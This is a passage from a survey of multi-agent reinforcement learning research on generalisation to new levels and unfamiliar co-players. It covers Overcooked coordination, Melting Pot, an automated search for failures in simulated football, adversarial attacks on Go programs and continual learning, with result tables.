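McKee and colleagues measured separately how much varied levels and varied co-players help. They used Traffic Navigation, in which eight players cross a grid to reach their goals without colliding, as well as HarvestPatch, Overcooked and Capture the Flag. For each game they generated training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, each containing all the smaller sets. They trained ten agents by self-play for each set size (nine in Capture the Flag) and tested them on 100 held-out levels.

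In all four games, training on more levels improved performance on new ones. Training on just ten levels instead of one considerably narrowed the generalisation gap, and at about 1,000 levels the gap was close to zero. A small part of this narrowing occurred because performance on the training levels tended to fall slightly.

The size of the effect differed between games. McKee and colleagues report F-statistics, which compare the variation between groups of runs with the random variation within them. If a and b are the two degrees of freedom, which depend on the numbers of groups and runs, differences between groups account for aF/(aF + b) of the total variation. The table applies this formula to their results.

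| Game | Number of levels: F for the gap | Share of variation | Population size: F for reward | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 4.8 | 30% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Traffic Navigation | 314.9 | 97% | 0.22 | 4% |
| Overcooked | 106.8 | 90% | 5.2 | 17% |
| Capture the Flag | 12.8 | 56% | Elo ratings only | – |

These shares measure how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how much reward it adds. In HarvestPatch, for example, some levels contain far more apples than others, so runs trained on a single level varied widely.

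For Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, from matches between all the teams.

| Training levels | Rating on the shared training level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Teams trained on 100 levels rated 121 points higher on the training level than teams trained on 10,000, but 121 points lower on new levels. On the usual Elo scale, a 121-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. Results on the training level followed the same pattern in Overcooked, where pairs did best after training on 100 or 1,000 levels.

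The Overcooked agents trained for 3 billion steps in kitchens with random counters, and each kitchen was checked to make sure soup could be made there. Agents in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge had shorter training and no such check, which may partly explain why they learnt so little.

In HarvestPatch, however, an agent earned the most when it had trained on one level and joined five players that had trained on 10,000. It earned the least when it had trained on 10,000 levels and the other five had trained on one. Training on many levels may have taught players to leave some apples so that more would grow, and a greedier newcomer could then pick them. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can earn more by exploiting others, so its reward alone is an unreliable measure of robustness.

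To study the effect of varied co-players, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. They measured variety by estimating how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same state. Larger populations were more varied by this measure in every game, but the variety made no detectable difference to rewards in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. It helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, ratings rose from 751 for a single agent to 936 for two, 1123 for eight and 1145 for 16, so most of the benefit came from the first few additional agents.

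These populations trained on only one level and were tested with unfamiliar co-players on that same level, so the experiment doesn't test whether varied co-players prepare an agent for new levels. The measure of variety counts differences in actions, but agents can act differently while following the same plan.

### Does Overcooked test coordination?

A low cross-play score can come from incompatible conventions or from unfamiliar states. To separate these causes, Gessler and colleagues modified the game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. In their version, Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button controls an odd-numbered and an even-numbered light bulb, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the pair needs no convention.

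Gessler and colleagues used self-play to train ten pairs of agents, each with an Alice and a Bob. Each Bob learnt to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used, and most pairings with Alices from other pairs failed. A Bob that had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of these Alices.

They then looked for the same problem in the five classic Overcooked layouts. During training, they repeatedly let ten agents play with one another, saved every tenth state from these games and started ordinary self-play episodes from the saved states. Each agent still learnt only by playing with itself, but it practised in situations that arise when different agents play together. The table gives average returns with and without these extra starting states.

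| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, extra states | Cross-play, extra states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play left almost no gap in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and the extra states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination because it mainly tests whether agents have seen enough states.

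The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where more than half of the gap remained. Gessler and colleagues think this layout has two equally good strategies, so conventions may still matter there. The training runs were also not fully independent, because the saved states came from games with the other agents. An onion on a particular counter, for example, could reveal something about how those agents play.

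If the argument is right, a method that scores well in cross-play on the classic layouts may only have given its agents practice in more states. This could be true of both population methods and Cross-Environment Cooperation, whose random kitchens expose agents to many situations. Such practice still makes an agent a better partner, even if the agent has learnt nothing about conventions. Agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration had learnt every step of the recipe, but when people left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

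Self-play baselines also differ a great deal between studies. In cross-play, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 257 in Cramped Room and 138 in Forced Coordination, while Kang and colleagues' averaged 187 and 10. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did as well in Cramped Room as Kang and colleagues' State-Blocked Coordination agents, which scored 256. The set-ups may not match exactly, but an improvement over self-play depends on how well the researchers trained the self-play agents.

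### A harder kitchen

Gessler and colleagues' replacement, OvercookedV2, adds several ingredients and a recipe that changes at random. Agents see only part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one of them can see the recipe. The other has to find out what to cook in one of three ways:

- In the grounded layouts, the informed agent can pay a small cost to press a button that shows its partner the recipe.
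- In the protocol layouts, there is no such button, but both agents learn whether a delivery was correct and can work out a code as they play.
- In the demonstration layouts, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the partner has to draw conclusions from the ingredients that the informed agent uses.

The table gives average returns in the simpler layout of each kind, with self-play before the slash and cross-play after it. Agents lose points for wrong deliveries, so returns can be negative.

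| Training method | Grounded | Protocol | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play, extra states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Extra states no longer solve the problem, although they help a lot in the demonstration layout. The self-play agents invented codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that strangers could not read. Fictitious co-play has small gaps between its self-play scores and its scores with strangers, mainly because its agents do poorly with everyone, possibly because their training population was small. No method came close to its self-play score with strangers in the protocol layout, where agents have to adapt during the game because a fixed policy cannot succeed.

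Researchers can test for such adaptation directly by giving partners a known trait. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used partners that were fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse, and let the agent decide which job its partner did. When partners had new combinations of speeds, recurrent agents trained with many partners received more reward than those trained with one, and they assigned partners to their faster job more often. A simple classifier could estimate the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, but much less accurately if the agent had trained without control over its partner's job. Training with varied partners may therefore teach an agent little about them unless that knowledge affects what the agent should do.

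### Unfamiliar groups in Melting Pot

Kitchen environments test only cooperation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a broader test with 21 games for two to 16 players, most of them with mixed motives. The paper calls the physical part of a game its substrate. Agents may train in the substrate without limit, but each of about 85 test scenarios places them in the same substrate with a background population of co-players they did not encounter in training.

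In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, who might disrupt their cooperation. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and may have to adopt the strangers' conventions. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent, which shows whether that agent depends on others to do part of the work. In a game about chemical reactions, for example, one algorithm's agents did well together but badly when copies of one agent filled every place, because some had specialised.

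Leibo and colleagues compared agents that learnt from their own reward with "prosocial" agents that learnt from the group's average reward. In Stag Hunt, where hunting together pays best but is risky if others don't join in, some prosocial agents matched the selfish ones during training. With agents they had not trained with, they scored much closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators and had not learnt to deal with players who took advantage of them.

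Selfish agents scored higher overall, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learnt to do significantly better than random. Players in that game earn rewards by picking berries, which grow only if someone cleans the river. The overall ranking also depends on whose rewards are counted. The main score includes only the tested agents' rewards, but the strangers they played with earned more on average when the tested agents were prosocial.

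Leibo and colleagues trained some agents directly on the test scenarios to estimate the best possible scores. In several competitive games, these agents did worse than agents trained by self-play, which had never seen the scenarios. Agents that started against the scenarios' strong background players struggled to learn at all, whereas self-play provided opponents that improved gradually.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added scenarios in which players have different roles and expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It was the basis for a 2023 contest on cooperation with new partners. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of the 23 teams in 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The highest-scoring entries stood out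 most in scenarios that required none of the abilities in the analysis, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner was a hand-written program tailored to each substrate.

The labels were crude, and some abilities appeared in very few scenarios, so the estimates for individual abilities are uncertain. But entrants clearly still specialised in the substrates, which they knew in advance, even though the co-players were held out. The 2024 contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies a similar design to language-model agents. Entrants developed their agents on one set of scenarios, and the organisers judged them on another.

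### Searching for failures in simulated football

A designer who uses a fixed set of test scenarios has to guess where an agent might fail. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) automated the search for failures with a method called MADRID, described in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with 11 players a side.

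A level in this search is a starting position for the ball and 20 players, leaving out the goalkeepers. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and compares TiZero with 51 reference teams, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple scripted teams. For every combination of ball area and reference team, it keeps the level with the highest estimated regret:

1. It picks a stored level and moves the ball and players slightly at random.
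2. The reference team plays TiZero from this position, and TiZero also plays a copy of itself.
3. A goal counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. The estimated regret is the reference team's result minus TiZero's result in the same position, averaged over four repetitions.
4. The new level replaces the stored one for its area and reference team if its regret is higher.

This is similar to how ACCEL edits training levels, but here the levels are used to diagnose a finished agent. The reference team doesn't have to be good overall, because if it does better than TiZero from one position, TiZero could have done better there.

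TiZero was slightly better than the reference teams on random levels, but on the levels that MADRID found, the reference teams scored against it about 70% of the time within 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000). TiZero passed to teammates who were plainly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles when a teammate was in a better position.

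The 70% does not estimate how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches, since some of these positions may never occur in them. MADRID also keeps the highest of many regret estimates, each based on only four games, so luck probably inflated some of the stored values. The recurring mistakes are better evidence than the exact figures. Samvelyan presents MADRID and MAESTRO as two parts of the same problem, finding weaknesses and training agents with fewer of them, but TiZero has not yet been trained on MADRID's levels.

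### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Go programs learn by self-play and beat the best human players by a wide margin. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in more than 97% of games, even though it loses to amateurs. It won by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges, in which stones are connected in a ring. One of the researchers learnt to use this strategy without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs.

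In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained a new adversary against each defended program, because a defence that stops the known attack might not stop a new one.

KataGo's developers had already added examples of the dangerous positions to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, with 8% as much computation as the defence had used, that adversary won 92% of its games. Another adversary won 91% with an unrelated trick.

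The next defence alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries. However, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program still won 81% of games when the program searched a moderate number of positions per move. The program did better with a far longer search, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games.

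Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It had the same weakness.

The defences stopped known attacks and made some new ones less reliable. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, which a person can learn to recognise from a few examples. Despite playing an enormous number of games, the programs had apparently learnt to handle particular versions of the position without learning the general idea, which is much the same failure as memorising levels.

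Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot to persist, because an opponent that shares it never exploits it. They ruled out one type of network as the cause but did not compare self-play with another training method, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. They name greater diversity in training as one of the main things missing.

An adversary can also attack through the environment. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the moves available to a self-play agent in small games, mostly versions of poker. In a game with 50 states, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random. In a game with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. Further training did not help the agents recover.

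### Remembering earlier kitchens

A curriculum that moves on to new levels also has to preserve what the agent learnt in the old ones. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training pairs of cooks in one random kitchen after another, for 100 million steps per kitchen, without returning to earlier ones. It then tested the cooks in every kitchen. A score of 1 means the pair delivered as many soups as one perfect cook could alone, so a score above 1 requires cooperation.

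| Training method | Easy kitchens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

With ordinary training, the cooks forgot almost everything. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered in earlier kitchens, and its online version lets old restrictions fade. PackNet reserves part of the network for each kitchen and then freezes that part.

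Short tests can be misleading. After ten easy kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and online EWC 1.55. After 100, online EWC still scored 1.45, but EWC had fallen to 0.23, because its accumulated restrictions left the network too little freedom to learn.

These scores measure memory, not the ability to cook in a new kitchen. The agents were always given the kitchen's identity, and the network had a separate output layer for each kitchen. Removing these layers reduced scores to about a third of their original value. The test is also harsher than most curricula; PLR, for example, returns to levels it has not replayed for a long time.

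Larger teams forgot more. In medium kitchens with online EWC, the forgetting score rose from 0.06 with two cooks to 0.82 with four, on a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete loss). Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the cooks interfering with one another as they all learn at once.

Changing partners caused forgetting even when the kitchen stayed the same. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent with eight frozen partners, one after another, in four of the classic layouts. With ordinary training, the agent lost much of its ability to work with earlier partners and hardly delivered any soup in Coordination Ring. With online EWC, it kept far more of that ability. Giving the agent a separate output layer for each partner improved online EWC further but did not help ordinary training, which kept overwriting the part of the network that all the outputs share.
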